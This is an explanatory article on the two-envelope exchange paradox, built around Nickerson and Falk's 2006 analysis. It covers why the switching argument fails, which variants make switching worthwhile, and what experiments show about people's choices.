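# Nickerson and Falk on the exchange paradox: why the argument for switching envelopes convinces, and where it fails

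## What is the exchange paradox, and what did Nickerson and Falk ask about it?

The exchange paradox, or two-envelope problem, is a puzzle in probability theory. Someone puts money into two identical envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other, and seals them. You pick one at random and may then keep it or switch to the other. Nothing distinguishes the envelopes, so it seems obvious that switching cannot matter. Yet a short calculation appears to show that the other envelope is worth a quarter more than yours, whichever one you hold.

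Mathematicians, economists, philosophers and psychologists have written about the puzzle but have not agreed on a diagnosis. In *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, the statistician Richard Gill (2021) compares the literature to a film franchise that keeps returning to the same premise, with each new author thinking the earlier ones missed the root of the matter. The psychologists Raymond Nickerson and Ruma Falk published a long treatment in 2006, "The exchange paradox: probabilistic and cognitive analysis of a psychological conundrum". They asked what is wrong with the calculation and why people find the error so hard to see.

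### Some terms from probability

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance or on facts you do not know. The number a die will show is a random variable, and if a 4 comes up, that 4 is one of its values.

The expected value of a random variable is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands tails and $40 if it lands heads has an expected value of $25, although it never pays $25.

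A conditional probability is the probability of something given a further fact. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, but given that the number is even, the probability is 1/3. Similarly, a conditional expectation is an average given a further fact. The expected roll of a fair die is 3.5, but given that the number is even, it is 4.

A prior is the set of probabilities you assign to the possible amounts before anyone opens an envelope. Suppose you know that the host rolled a die, put that many dollars in one envelope, and put twice as much in the other. Your prior then gives probability 1/6 to each of six pairs, from $1 and $2 up to $6 and $12. People usually tell the puzzle without such a rule, and much of the difficulty comes from that omission.

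### The switching argument

Suppose you open your envelope and find $20. The other envelope must hold either $10 or $40. You chose blindly, so each possibility seems to have probability 1/2. The average of $10 and $40 is $25, which is $5 more than you have. If you care only about the average amount you end up with (economists call this being risk-neutral), you should switch.

Nothing here depends on the figure of $20. Gill lays out the general argument in twelve steps, of which the first eight make the case for switching. In slightly different words they run:

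1. Write A for the amount in your envelope.
2. You picked at random, so A has probability 1/2 of being the smaller amount and probability 1/2 of being the larger.
3. The other envelope holds 2A or A/2.
4. It holds 2A if yours is the smaller amount.
5. It holds A/2 if yours is the larger amount.
6. So 2A and A/2 have probability 1/2 each.
7. The expected value of the other envelope is (1/2)(2A) + (1/2)(A/2) = 5A/4.
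8. Since 5A/4 is more than A, you gain on average by switching.

A can be any amount, so if you would want to switch whatever sum you found, you may as well switch without opening the envelope. Gill makes this point against writers who assume that a calculation in terms of A only makes sense for a player who has looked inside.

### Why the conclusion cannot be right

The remaining four steps of the argument use its own reasoning to undermine it. Once you have switched, you can call the amount in your new envelope B and reason as before. The envelope you gave up is now "the other envelope", so its expected value is 5B/4, and you should switch back. Then you should switch again, and so on without end. The arithmetic is also contradictory. If the second envelope is worth 5/4 of the first, and the first is worth 5/4 of the second, then the first is worth 25/16 of itself, even though the amount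 in it hasn't changed.

Looking inside the envelope ends this loop, because a player who has seen $20 knows what switching back would bring. But a second contradiction remains even when players look. In 1989 the economist Barry Nalebuff, in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, described two players, Ali and Baba, who hold one envelope each. Each looks privately at the contents, and they may then trade if both agree. Suppose Ali finds $20 and Baba finds $40. Ali reasons that Baba has $10 or $40, and expects to gain $5 by trading. Baba reasons that Ali has $20 or $80, and expects to gain $10. Together they expect to gain $15, but the envelopes hold $60 in total whether or not they trade, so whatever one player gains, the other must lose.

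One of Nalebuff's readers, Lawrence Waldman, replied that both players could be right if gains and losses are counted in percentages. When Ali swaps $20 for $40, she gains 100 percent, and when Baba swaps $40 for $20, he loses only 50 percent. The average is a gain of 25 percent, the same as in the switching argument. Nalebuff accepts the arithmetic, but it does not remove the contradiction, because players who have looked in their envelopes also expect a gain in dollars. Ali expects to gain $5 and Baba expects to gain $10, but they cannot both gain money from the same swap.

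If you have not looked in your envelope, switching gives you no expected gain. Call the smaller amount X. Your envelope holds X or 2X with probability 1/2 each, so its expected value is 3X/2, and the same is true of the other envelope. If you switch, you are equally likely to gain X or lose X. *A Concise Resolution to the Two Envelope Paradox* (2012) quotes Falk and Nickerson's 2009 conclusion: "Without seeing the value in one's envelope, one should be indifferent."

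The calculation with X and the calculation with A both start from a random choice and a factor of two, and both use probabilities of one half, but they give different results. The puzzle is to explain where the calculation with A goes wrong. Gill insists that a correct proof that switching sealed envelopes is pointless does not solve it.

### Neckties, purses, cards and envelopes

The puzzle is older than its envelope version. In 1942 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described two people who each claim to have the finer necktie. A third person judges, and the winner must give his tie to the loser as consolation. Each man reasons that he knows what he may lose, but that any tie he gains will be better than his own, so the game favours him. Kraitchik also told the story with purses, where whoever has more pennies gives them all to the other. He answered that if every number of pennies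 up to some maximum is equally likely, each player's possible gains match his possible losses. J. E. Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953) has a card version, which Littlewood credited to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. One card has 0 and 1 on its two sides, ten cards have 1 and 2, a hundred have 2 and 3, and so on without end. Two players each see one side of a card, and the higher number wins. A player who sees a 2 reasons that it is the higher number on ten cards and the lower on a hundred, so he puts his chance of winning at 1 in 11. The other player reaches the same figure for himself. The recreational mathematics writer Martin Gardner retold Kraitchik's game with wallets in *Aha! Gotcha* (1982). He knew that the game is fair but could not locate the fault in the players' reasoning, and he admitted that he had been "unable to find a way to make this clear in any simple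 manner". The statistician Sandy Zabell introduced the envelope version in 1988, having heard it from an acquaintance at a software company, and named this family of puzzles the "exchange paradox". Zabell passed the problem to the economist Hal Varian, who passed it to Nalebuff. Nalebuff set it for the readers of an economics journal that year and published their answers, with his own comments, in 1989.

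Nalebuff published two problems that sound alike. In one, the host fills both envelopes and then shuffles them, as in the story at the start. In the other, the host fills Ali's envelope and then tosses a coin to decide whether Baba's gets double or half Ali's amount. The switching argument is worded the same way in both, but in the coin-toss version its advice is sound for one of the players.

The paradox doesn't depend on doubling either. Nalebuff reports a variant from the economist Andrew Postlewaite in which two people wear consecutive whole numbers on their foreheads, and each can read only the other's. Whoever has the higher number collects that many dollars from the other. If you see 43 on your opponent, your own number is 42 or 44, so you stand to lose $43 or win $44. That looks slightly better than a fair bet, and your opponent thinks so too.

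### The 2006 paper and its two questions

Nickerson and Falk were psychologists who came to this literature late. Nickerson was an American who had been a senior vice president at the technology company BBN and a research professor at Tufts University. He had written on confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what you already believe) and, in *Cognition and Chance* (2004), on how people reason about probability. Falk taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she had written her doctorate on the perception of chance under Amos Tversky, a central figure in the study of human judgment. She had worked on similar puzzles before, publishing a paper with Maya Bar-Hillel in 1982 on brain-teasers about conditional probability.

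Nickerson and Falk's 2006 paper in *Thinking & Reasoning* asked a mathematical question, what is wrong with the switching argument, and a psychological one, why it persuades people, including those who can see that its conclusion is absurd. Answering one does not necessarily answer the other. Gardner reached the right verdict on the wallet game and still felt drawn to the wrong reasoning, which suggests that ignorance of probability is not the only reason the argument persuades people.

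Two papers from 2013 are the source for what Nickerson and Falk concluded. In *Probabilistic reasoning in the two-envelope problem*, the psychologist Bruce Burns draws on their analysis of different versions of the puzzle. Their analysis gives the best policy for each version, which may be to always switch, always keep, decide by the amount you see, or be indifferent. In *Egocentric framing*, Navon, Kaplan and Kasten cite Nickerson and Falk's paper as a review of the variants. They also attribute to it the argument that switching is often justifiable in some variants, given sensible and perhaps unstated assumptions about the amounts.

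Counting the people who switch doesn't show how many were misled by the switching argument. Suppose a student opens an envelope, finds $1, and switches because she thinks nobody would bother to put fifty cents in an envelope. She has a good reason to switch, but it rests on her belief about which amounts are likely, not on the switching argument. To tell a mistake from a reasonable choice, an experimenter needs to know the best choice in that version of the game and what the player believed about the money. The mathematical half of the project therefore has to come before the psychological half.

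Navon and colleagues do not dispute that people sometimes switch for sensible reasons. They are more interested in the fact that people learn "choose the option with the higher expected value" as a standard of good decision-making, yet here the rule seems, even to experts, to prescribe something silly. Their complaint is fair if the aim is to explain why the written argument convinces people, but it has less force as a complaint about explaining what people do with an envelope in their hands, since they may never have gone through the eight steps.

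Falk had discussed the puzzle with Clifford Konold in 1992, before the 2006 paper with Nickerson. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson published "Keep or trade? An experimental study of the exchange paradox", which reports three experiments in which college students chose between envelopes in several versions of the game. The versions gave enough information to determine the best choice or to justify having no preference. Five years later Burns still counted it as the only published paper on how people respond to the problem.

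Also in 2008, Falk explained to statistics teachers in *The Unrelenting Exchange Paradox* that the argument uses one symbol both for a random variable and for two different values of it. According to Gill, her article takes the exact wording of the puzzle from Wikipedia, which cites Falk for that wording, so the standard statement is now more or less fixed. In 2009 she and Nickerson published a three-page note, "An inside look at the two envelopes paradox", in the same teaching journal. In 2014 Nickerson, Butler, Nathaniel Delaney-Busch and Michael Carlin published a study of how the range of possible pay-offs affects the choice to keep or trade. According to its abstract, as given in the philosophy index PhilPeople, the problem had prompted much discussion of probabilistic reasoning "but relatively little experimentation".

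## Which step of the switching argument is wrong?

The error is in steps 6 and 7, where 2A and A/2 are each given probability 1/2 and averaged to get 5A/4. It is unclear whether this is an overall average, taken over everything the envelopes might hold, or a conditional expectation given the amount in your envelope. The calculation fails either way, but for different reasons. According to Gill, philosophers tend to assume an overall average and probabilists a conditional one, which helps to explain why their diagnoses differ.

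### If 5A/4 is an overall average

Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. If you have the $10, then A is 10 and the other envelope holds 2A, or $20. If you have the $20, then A is 20 and the other envelope holds A/2, or $10. So both envelopes are worth $15 on average. You get 5A/4 only by wrongly treating A as the same number in both cases. If A were 10 in both, the other envelope would hold $20 or $5, and if A were 20 in both, it would hold $40 or $10, but neither envelope can hold $5 or $40.

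If the envelopes hold fixed amounts x and 2x, A stands for x in the term (1/2)(2A) and for 2x in the term (1/2)(A/2). Falk pointed out this double use of one symbol in 2008. With the correct value in each term, the sum is 3x/2, which agrees with the earlier calculation with X.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Dever, in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, propose a rule that would block the mistake. A variable may appear in an expectation formula only if its expected value is the same in every case you are averaging over. The amount A in your envelope violates this rule, because you would expect it to be less if you learned that yours was the smaller one. The total T of both envelopes satisfies the rule. The other envelope holds 2T/3 or T/3, which averages T/2, and the same is true of yours.

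Gill thinks it far-fetched that anyone would mean an overall average in this argument, though he says many lay readers interpret it that way. Because the result is stated in terms of A, he finds it at least as natural to read it as an average given A.

### If 5A/4 is an average given the amount you hold

If we now fix the amount in your envelope at some number a, the other envelope holds 2a or a/2, and a is the same number in both terms. The amounts are therefore right, and the error is in the probabilities. Step 2 is true as long as you know nothing about the amount, but step 6 requires the probability that yours is the smaller to be 1/2 given that you hold a, whatever a is. This fails in the die game from the previous section, where an envelope with $1 is certainly the smaller and one with $12 is certainly the larger.

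You can come to hold a in two ways. Either the host filled the envelopes with a and 2a and you picked the smaller, or the host used a/2 and a and you picked the larger. Your blind choice favours neither, so only the prior matters:

P(yours is smaller, given a) = P(pair is a, 2a) / [P(pair is a, 2a) + P(pair is a/2, a)]

If your envelope holds a, the probability p that the other holds 2a is 1/2 only when the pairs (a/2, a) and (a, 2a) are equally likely. The other envelope is worth 2ap + (a/2)(1 − p) on average, which is more than a whenever p is above 1/3. So switching can be a good bet even when your envelope is probably the larger one.

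### Why the odds cannot be even at every amount

Suppose the other envelope were equally likely to hold half or double your amount, whatever that amount was. Even odds at $2 require the pairs ($1, $2) and ($2, $4) to be equally likely. Even odds at $4 require the same of ($2, $4) and ($4, $8), and so on through endless doublings, so every pair must have the same probability. If that probability is one in a million, the probabilities of the first million and one pairs add up to more than 1. Any other positive number fails in the same way, and if the probability is zero, the whole chain adds up to zero. Equal weights on infinitely many pairs form an improper prior, so no real probability distribution can make step 6 true for every a.

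Falk made this point well before her work with Nickerson. Falk and Konold (1992), in *The Psychology of Learning Probability*, traced the paradox to unstated, contradictory assumptions. A reader who accepts even odds at every amount has unknowingly accepted "an impossible statistical experiment".

To give even odds, this prior has to spread the probability evenly over doublings, so that the smaller amount is as likely to be between $4 and $8 as between $8 and $16. Spreading it evenly over all sums of money doesn't give even odds, as the philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (1994). In his example, the smaller amount is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1,000. If you find about $100, the other envelope is twice as likely to hold about $200 as about $50. This is because, for your envelope to be the larger one and hold between $99 and $101, the smaller amount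 has to fall between $49.50 and $50.50, a range only half as wide.

Gill also gives a short proof that covers every proper prior. Let A be the amount in your envelope and B the amount in the other, and suppose first that their averages are finite.

1. In the cases where A is larger than B, the average of A must be larger than the average of B.
2. The envelopes are interchangeable, so the average of B when A is larger equals the average of A when B is larger.
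3. So A has a higher average when it is the larger amount than when it is the smaller.

A is therefore not independent of whether it is the smaller amount. Independence is symmetric, so the chance that A is the smaller amount must also depend on the value of A and cannot always be 1/2. If the averages are infinite, Gill maps the amounts into a bounded range with a function that keeps them in order (he uses the arctangent), then repeats the three steps.

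The proof doesn't use the factor of two, so it applies to neckties and wallets as well. It also connects the two readings of 5A/4, because the philosophers and the probabilists are objecting to the same dependence. The philosophers object that the expected value of A changes with whether A is the smaller amount, and the probabilists object that the chance of A being the smaller amount changes with A.

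### An example with ten amounts

A prior can still give even odds for almost every amount. Suppose the smaller amount is $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $512, each with probability 1/10. If you hold anything from $2 to $512, the other envelope is equally likely to hold twice or half as much, so it is worth 5/4 of yours on average. The switching argument goes wrong only if you hold $1, when the other envelope must hold $2, or $1,024, when it must hold $512.

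| Amount you hold | Chance of holding it | Average gain from switching | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/20 | $1 | $0.05 |
| $2 to $512 (nine amounts) | 1/10 each | a quarter of the amount | $25.55 in total |
| $1,024 | 1/20 | −$512 | −$25.60 |

Nineteen times out of twenty, you hold an amount at which switching is a good bet, and these cases add $25.60 to the average gain from switching. In the remaining case, you hold $1,024 and lose $512 by switching, which lowers that average by $25.60. So a player who always switches gains nothing on average.

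The gains and losses also cancel with other numbers. In 2000 the philosophers Clark and Shackel proved this in *The Two-envelope Paradox* for any prior with a maximum amount. Switching from $8 to $16 gains $8, and switching from $16 to $8 loses $8. You were equally likely to pick either envelope of that pair, so the gain and the loss are equally probable and cancel. The same is true of every other pair. The result also holds without a maximum, as long as the average amount in an envelope is finite.

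Gill nevertheless calls it a "cheap way out" to dismiss the argument only because no proper prior satisfies it exactly. Someone who knows almost nothing about the amounts might have a prior like the one above but with far more doublings. Steps 6 and 7 would then be nearly right, and Gill places the error in step 8, which treats a higher expected value as a reason to switch. With a prior that wide, a few enormous and unlikely amounts make up almost all of the expected value. If the smaller amount is equally likely to be any of a hundred successive doublings, 94 of the hundred are below the average, so the average is a poor guide to what you will find, even though it and all the amounts are finite.

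### A proper prior that favours switching at every amount

The top amount prevents the paradox in the ten-amount game, but some proper priors still generate it. Broome (1995) described such priors in *The two-envelope paradox*. Two philosophers, Castell and Batens, had published what they took to be a proof that the paradox needs an improper prior, but Chalmers found a mistake in it in 1994. Clark and Shackel credit Broome with the following example of a proper prior that generates the paradox.

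The host tosses a biased coin, which lands tails two times in three, until it lands heads. If n is the number of tails, the smaller amount is 2ⁿ dollars. This amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and in general 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to 1.

Each pair is two-thirds as likely as the one before it. So if you hold any amount a above $1, the probability that yours is the smaller amount is (2/3)/(2/3 + 1), or 2/5. (Gill prints 3/5, which is the probability that yours is the larger, but his final result is correct.) The other envelope is then worth (2/5)(2a) + (3/5)(a/2) = 11a/10 on average. If you hold $1, the other envelope holds $2. You therefore expect to gain by switching whatever you hold, so the paradox remains, with 11/10 replacing the incorrect figure of 5/4.

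Switching can be favorable on average at every amount only when the expected amount in an envelope is infinite. If the expected values are finite and the other envelope (B) is worth more on average than yours (A) at every amount in A, then averaging over those amounts makes B worth more than A overall. But the envelopes are interchangeable, so they must have the same expected value. With this prior, the expected value of the smaller amount is 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + ..., where each term is 4/3 of the one before. The sum grows without limit, although every amount you could find is finite.

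The average gain from switching then has no value at all. To calculate it, you would add up every possible gain and loss, each multiplied by its probability:

1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

The first two terms come from the pair ($1, $2), the next two from ($2, $4), and so on. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so the result depends on how you group the terms:

- Grouped by pair of envelopes, every gain cancels its matching loss and the total is 0.
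- Grouped by the amount in your envelope, the series becomes 1/6 + (−1/6 + 2/9) + (−2/9 + 8/27) + …, where every group is positive and the total grows without limit.
- Grouped by the amount in the other envelope, every group is negative and the total falls without limit.

The switching argument groups cases by the amount in your own envelope. Ackermans (2025) proves in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* that the overall expected gain from switching is either zero or undefined, whatever the prior.

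### What goes wrong in the infinite case

The philosopher of science Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, accepts that switching has a positive expected gain at each particular amount. In a long series of games, for example, if you switch whenever you hold $16, you gain an average of $1.60 in those games. But it does not follow that you gain on average over the whole series. Rare games with huge gains or losses keep shifting the running average, so it never settles. Norton shows that for any figure, however large, the average gain or loss per game will eventually be more likely than not to exceed it.

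Chalmers reached a similar view in stages. In 1994 he thought it was enough to note that the expected values are infinite, since infinity often behaves strangely. He later decided that this resolved the numerical contradiction but not the question of what to do. Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, therefore offers a simpler game. For each envelope separately, the host tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and puts in 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each envelope has an infinite expected value. Any sum you find in yours is finite, so you would want to swap it for the other envelope, even though neither envelope was the better choice before you looked.

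The game is a counterexample to the seemingly undeniable principle that if switching is better given each possible amount, then switching is better overall. Chalmers therefore concludes that in the original paradox, if the expected amount is finite, it is false that you should want to switch at every amount, and if it is infinite, that can be true but doesn't imply that you should switch without looking.

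Clark and Shackel object that infinity is not what makes these cases paradoxical. They construct a prior for which the expected amount in each envelope is infinite, but the gains from switching add up to 7/12 of a dollar when grouped by the amount in your own envelope, −7/12 when grouped by the amount in the other envelope, and 0 when grouped by pair. The 7/12 figure is finite, so the objection to infinite gains doesn't apply to it. They argue that only the grouping by pair is correct, because it counts each gain together with the equally likely loss that matches it.

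Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2003 that the expected gain is undefined, so decision theory doesn't determine whether you should switch. Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answered that Meacham and Weisberg had abandoned the problem. They compare the standard game with one in which the host fills your envelope first and then puts half or double that amount in the other, with probabilities that depend on the amount in yours. The overall expected gain is undefined in both games, but they say you should switch in the new game and be indifferent in the standard one. In their view, the right way to group the gains depends on how the money got into the envelopes.

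This is hard to accept, because with the probabilities they specify, the two games give every combination of amounts the same chance. Someone who saw only the results of many games could not tell which version had produced them, and a habit of switching would do no better in one than in the other. Ackermans has a more basic objection to the 7/12, which is an average of the gains you would expect after looking in your envelope. It means that you will probably want to switch once you have looked, but it isn't the expected gain of switching now, which doesn't exist. Norton and Chalmers seem to have the stronger case, though Clark and Shackel do show that the paradox can arise without an infinite average gain.

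### Is there a single error?

Gill thinks it is a mistake to look for a single wrong step. The twelve steps don't settle what their author meant, and where the argument fails depends on how you fill that in. If 5A/4 is an overall average, the probabilities are right but the amounts are wrong. If it is an average given A, the error is in the probabilities instead. If the author had an extremely wide prior in mind, the amounts and probabilities are both nearly right, and the error is in step 8.

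Ackermans agrees that the informal argument is unclear, but thinks philosophers have found something worth studying in it. He writes out four precise versions and finds a different fault in each. The "naive" version confuses the actual amount in your envelope with its expected value. The infinite version has five variants, of which one contains a mathematical mistake and the other four rely on doubtful decision rules.

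The arithmetic in the "ratio" version is correct. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, the other envelope holds either 2 or 1/2 times as much as yours, and the average of those ratios is 5/4. But the average ratio of your envelope to the other is also 5/4, so the average ratio gives no reason to prefer either envelope. The ratio measures money in units of the amount in your envelope, and that unit is larger exactly when switching loses.

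The remaining version treats your amount as fixed but unknown and considers only whether the other envelope holds double or half. This ignores your uncertainty about the amount itself, which matters to the decision. Switching gains you $1 if you hold the smallest possible amount, say $1, but loses you $100 if you hold the largest, say $200.

The economist Aris Spanos, by contrast, offers a single diagnosis. In *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum* (2025), he says that the usual set-up does not define proper random variables, because the symbol for the amount in your envelope stands for two unknown values, θ and 2θ. Once he defines both envelopes in terms of θ, each is worth 1.5θ on average and the player is indifferent. This answer is sound if 5A/4 is an overall average, and it is close to what Falk said in 2008. But Spanos also says that it makes no difference whether the player has looked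 inside, and his solution is inadequate for a player who has. A player who finds $40 needs to know whether θ is more likely to be 20 or 40, and can't work that out from an average of 1.5θ. The amount in your envelope is also a proper random variable, since in the ten-amount game it has eleven possible values with definite probabilities.

Falk's work fits Gill's view better than Spanos's, because she has given two diagnoses, each correct for a different version of the argument. In 1992, she and Konold blamed an impossible prior, which is the error if 5A/4 is an average given the amount you hold. In 2008, she blamed using one symbol with two meanings, which is the error if 5A/4 is an overall average.

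## When does switching pay?

The switching argument fails in the standard game, where the host fills both envelopes and you pick one at random, but its conclusion is correct in some other versions. Nickerson and Falk surveyed eight variants in their 2006 paper. The right choice depends on how the host filled the envelopes, which one you hold, whether you know which it is, and whether you have looked inside.

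### When the host fills one envelope first

In Nalebuff's coin-toss game, switching pays for Ali. The host fills her envelope before tossing a coin to decide what goes in Baba's, so her amount gives no information about the toss. Whatever she has, Baba is equally likely to have twice as much or half as much, so his envelope is worth 5/4 of hers on average. If Ali knows that the host filled hers first, she should switch, and she can work this out without a prior and without looking inside. Gill's proof that the amount in an envelope must carry some information about whether it is the smaller one doesn't apply here, because it requires the envelopes to be interchangeable.

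Baba should keep his envelope if he hasn't looked in it. If Ali has m dollars, Baba has 2m or m/2, so by switching he would give up an average of 5m/4 for m. If he applies the 5/4 calculation to his own amount, he uses one symbol for two different sums, as in the standard game. Tsikogiannopoulos (2014), in *Variations on the Two Envelopes Problem*, reaches the same conclusions for sealed envelopes. Ali expects to gain m/4 by switching and Baba expects to lose m/4, so they no longer both expect to profit from the same swap. If neither knows whose envelope came first, both should be indifferent to switching.

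Looking inside changes nothing for Ali, but it can change Baba's choice. Suppose he finds X, and let f(x) be the prior probability that the host put x in Ali's envelope. Nalebuff gives Baba's probability that Ali has twice his amount:

P(Ali has 2X, given that Baba has X) = f(2X) / [f(X/2) + f(2X)]

Baba gains on average by switching if the probability that Ali has 2X is above 1/3, that is, if f(2X) is more than half of f(X/2). Tsikogiannopoulos instead tells Baba to keep his envelope whatever he finds, assuming that the players have no prior beliefs about the amounts. This can't be right as general advice, because if Baba finds $1 and knows that the host never starts with less than $1, he can be certain that Ali has $2.

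### A worked example

Burns describes a version of this game that Butler and Nickerson used in their experiments. The first envelope, E1, holds a random amount between $1 and $100. The second, E2, holds twice or half as much, depending on a coin toss. Butler and Nickerson varied whether the player had E1 or E2, whether she knew which, and whether she opened it. If she doesn't know which envelope she has, her reasoning is the same with either, so there are six situations.

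The calculation below applies these rules but does not come from Nickerson and Falk's paper. It assumes that E1 is equally likely to hold any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and that you alone decide whether to switch. The averages are the amounts you end up with if you choose as well as possible.

| Your envelope | Best choice if sealed | Average | Best choice if opened | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
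| E1, and you know it | Switch | $63.13 | Switch at every amount | $63.13 |
| E2, and you know it | Keep | $63.13 | Switch at $50 or less, keep above | $74.13 |
| You don't know which | Indifferent | $56.81 | Switch at $100 or less, keep above | $66.25 |

E1 averages $50.50, and E2 averages 5/4 of that, $63.125. So you should switch if you know you have E1, and keep your envelope if you know you have E2 and it is still sealed. Burns says that Nickerson and Falk's analysis also favours switching from E1, because E2 came from E1 by a fair toss.

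Now suppose you know that you have E2, open it, and find $20. The coin either doubled $10 or halved $40, and the two are equally likely, so E1 is worth $25 on average and you should switch. If you find $60, the coin must have doubled $30, because E1 cannot hold $120, and you should keep. The same is true of any amount above $50. At $50 or less, E1 is worth at least 5/4 of what you have. (If you find an odd number of dollars, or a sum with fifty cents in it, E1 certainly holds double.)

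Switching from E2 is a good bet at every amount up to $50 but a bad bet when the envelope is sealed. Switching at $50 or less adds $11 to your overall average, but switching above $50 subtracts $23.625. When the envelope is sealed, you can't see the amount, so you can't limit switching to $50 or less.

If you don't know which envelope you have and it is sealed, both are worth $56.81 on average, halfway between the averages for E1 and E2. If you open it and find $20, this could have come about in four ways:

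- You have E1, and the coin put $40 in E2.
- You have E1, and the coin put $10 in E2.
- You have E2, and the coin doubled the $10 in E1.
- You have E2, and the coin halved the $40 in E1.

Each of the four cases has probability 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/2, or 1/400. The other envelope is therefore worth (40 + 10 + 10 + 40)/4 = $25 on average, so switching pays.

If you find $60, the last of these ways is impossible, because it would require $120 in E1. In the remaining three, the other envelope holds $120, $30 and $30. These amounts average (120 + 30 + 30)/3 = $60, so switching makes no difference on average. If you find more than $100, you must have E2, and the coin must have doubled E1, so keeping your envelope is better.

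Odd amounts between $50 and $100 are an exception to the pattern at $60. If you find $61, you must have E1, because E2 could hold $61 only if E1 held $122 or $30.50, and the host could not have put either amount in E1. The other envelope then holds $122 or $30.50, an average of $76.25, so you should switch. This exception arises because the host uses whole dollars, but it shows how much the best choice can depend on details of how the host picked the money.

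### When both players must agree

In Nalebuff's game, Ali and Baba trade only if both want to, which matters if each has looked and knows the maximum. Suppose they play with the amounts above, and Ali holds E1 while Baba holds E2. Baba will refuse to trade if he has more than $50. Now suppose Ali has more than $25. If Baba has twice as much, he has more than $50 and will refuse, so he could agree only if he has half as much. Ali should therefore refuse too. By the same reasoning, Baba should refuse above $12.50, Ali above $6.25, and so on down to the smallest amounts. They never trade, even though Ali would gain 25 percent on average if she could swap without Baba's consent.

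Nalebuff credits the idea of using an upper limit to Hal Varian. Tsikogiannopoulos gives a version with cheques for between 50 and 1,600 euros, in which a player who finds 100 euros should refuse to trade, although averaging 50 and 200 suggests a gain of 25 euros. The argument works only if each player is confident that the other has followed the whole chain of reasoning. If Ali thinks Baba will accept any offer, she should still want to trade.

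### Opening an envelope in the standard game

Looking inside an envelope can also be useful in the standard game. Falk and Nickerson wrote in a 2009 note that a player who has opened an envelope should base her decision on the amount she finds and her own probabilities. Harvey Mudd College's *Two Envelopes Paradox* gives a simple example in which a player who knows that the envelopes hold $5 and $10 should switch only if she sees $5.

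According to Gill, if you know the prior but not the pair of amounts, there is typically a threshold above which you should keep your envelope. *The two envelopes probability paradox* (2012) uses an exponential prior, where larger amounts are steadily less likely. If the smaller amount averages $50 under this prior, the threshold is about $139, and switching only below it raises your average from $75 to about $84.

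Gill adds that "all kinds of strange things can happen", and some priors have no single threshold. If the smaller amount is either $10 or $40, switching gains money at $10 and $40 but loses money at $20 and $80.

You can also gain without knowing the prior. The idea comes from a puzzle that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1987. Someone writes two different numbers on slips of paper, and you see one of them, chosen at random. The puzzle is to guess whether it is the larger, with a better than even chance of being right. In the solution Gill explains, you pick a random number, by a method that gives every interval some chance of containing it, and treat it as if it were the number you can't see. If your random number falls between the two on the slips, you are certain to guess correctly. Otherwise you are right half the time, so your overall chance is above one half.

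With envelopes, you would switch if the amount you find is below your random number, which makes you less likely to switch the more you find. Abbott, Davis and Parrondo (2010), in *The two-envelope problem revisited*, build on Cover's idea with a random choice whose bias depends on the amount you see. Burns sets out the calculation. Let the envelopes hold x and 2x, and let P(y) be your chance of switching when you find y. Half the time you find x, and you end up with 2x if you switch and x if you keep. The other half of the time you find 2x, and you end up with x if you switch and 2x if you keep. Averaging these gives:

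Expected return = 3x/2 + (x/2)[P(x) − P(2x)]

Suppose the envelopes hold $50 and $100, and you switch with probability 0.6 at $50 and 0.3 at $100. When you find $50, you end up with 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $50 = $80 on average. When you find $100, you end up with 0.3 × $50 + 0.7 × $100 = $85. The overall average is $82.50, compared with $75 if you always keep or always switch. If you reversed the two probabilities, so that you switched more often at the higher sum, your average would fall to $67.50.

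By the formula, switching a sealed envelope gains nothing on average. If you haven't looked, your chance of switching can't depend on the amount, so P(x) and P(2x) are equal and the expected return is 3x/2, whether you always switch, never switch or toss a coin. The gain comes from letting the amount you see affect whether you switch, and keeping the larger amount contributes as much to it as switching from the smaller.

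*The Two-envelope Problem* (2015) maintains that a player who doesn't know the distribution of amounts has nothing to gain from switching. This is correct for a player who switches at every amount. But a player whose chance of switching always falls as the amount rises will average more than 3x/2 when the envelopes hold x and 2x, whatever the distribution. With $50 and $100, for example, that player averages more than $75.

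The gain may be very small, however. Consider the ten pairs from ($1, $2) to ($512, $1,024). Your chance of switching can fall by at most 1 in total between $1 and $1,024, so it falls by no more than 1/10 between the two amounts in at least one of these pairs. For that pair, if x is the smaller amount, the rule adds at most x/20 to an average of 3x/2, or about 3 percent. To gain more, you need your chance of switching to fall mostly across the range where the amounts are likely to be, and for that you need some idea of the prior.

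You also need the prior to find the best rule, which is to switch when the chance that the other envelope holds double is above 1/3 and to keep your envelope when it is below 1/3. The prior determines that chance for each amount you might see. Randomising is no better than the best fixed choice at any amount, and McDonnell, Grant and colleagues (2011) also call randomised switching suboptimal in *Gain from the two-envelope problem via information asymmetry*. Randomising is useful mainly to a player who doesn't know the prior.

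## Why does the argument convince, and what do people choose?

Anyone who believed the switching argument would always switch, but most people keep their envelope, even just after reading the argument. Navon and colleagues asked 90 psychology students in Haifa to imagine the standard game with sealed envelopes, and 8 said they would switch. The students then read a short version of the argument, with instructions to think for at least a minute, and answered again. Now 11 said they would switch. Five students had changed from keeping to switching, two had changed from switching to keeping, and 77 chose to keep their envelope both times.

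These numbers probably understate the argument's appeal. A student who felt torn could safely keep the sealed envelope, since doing so loses nothing on average. The students also reported only their choice, and someone can find every step of the argument plausible but still refuse to act on a conclusion they know is absurd.

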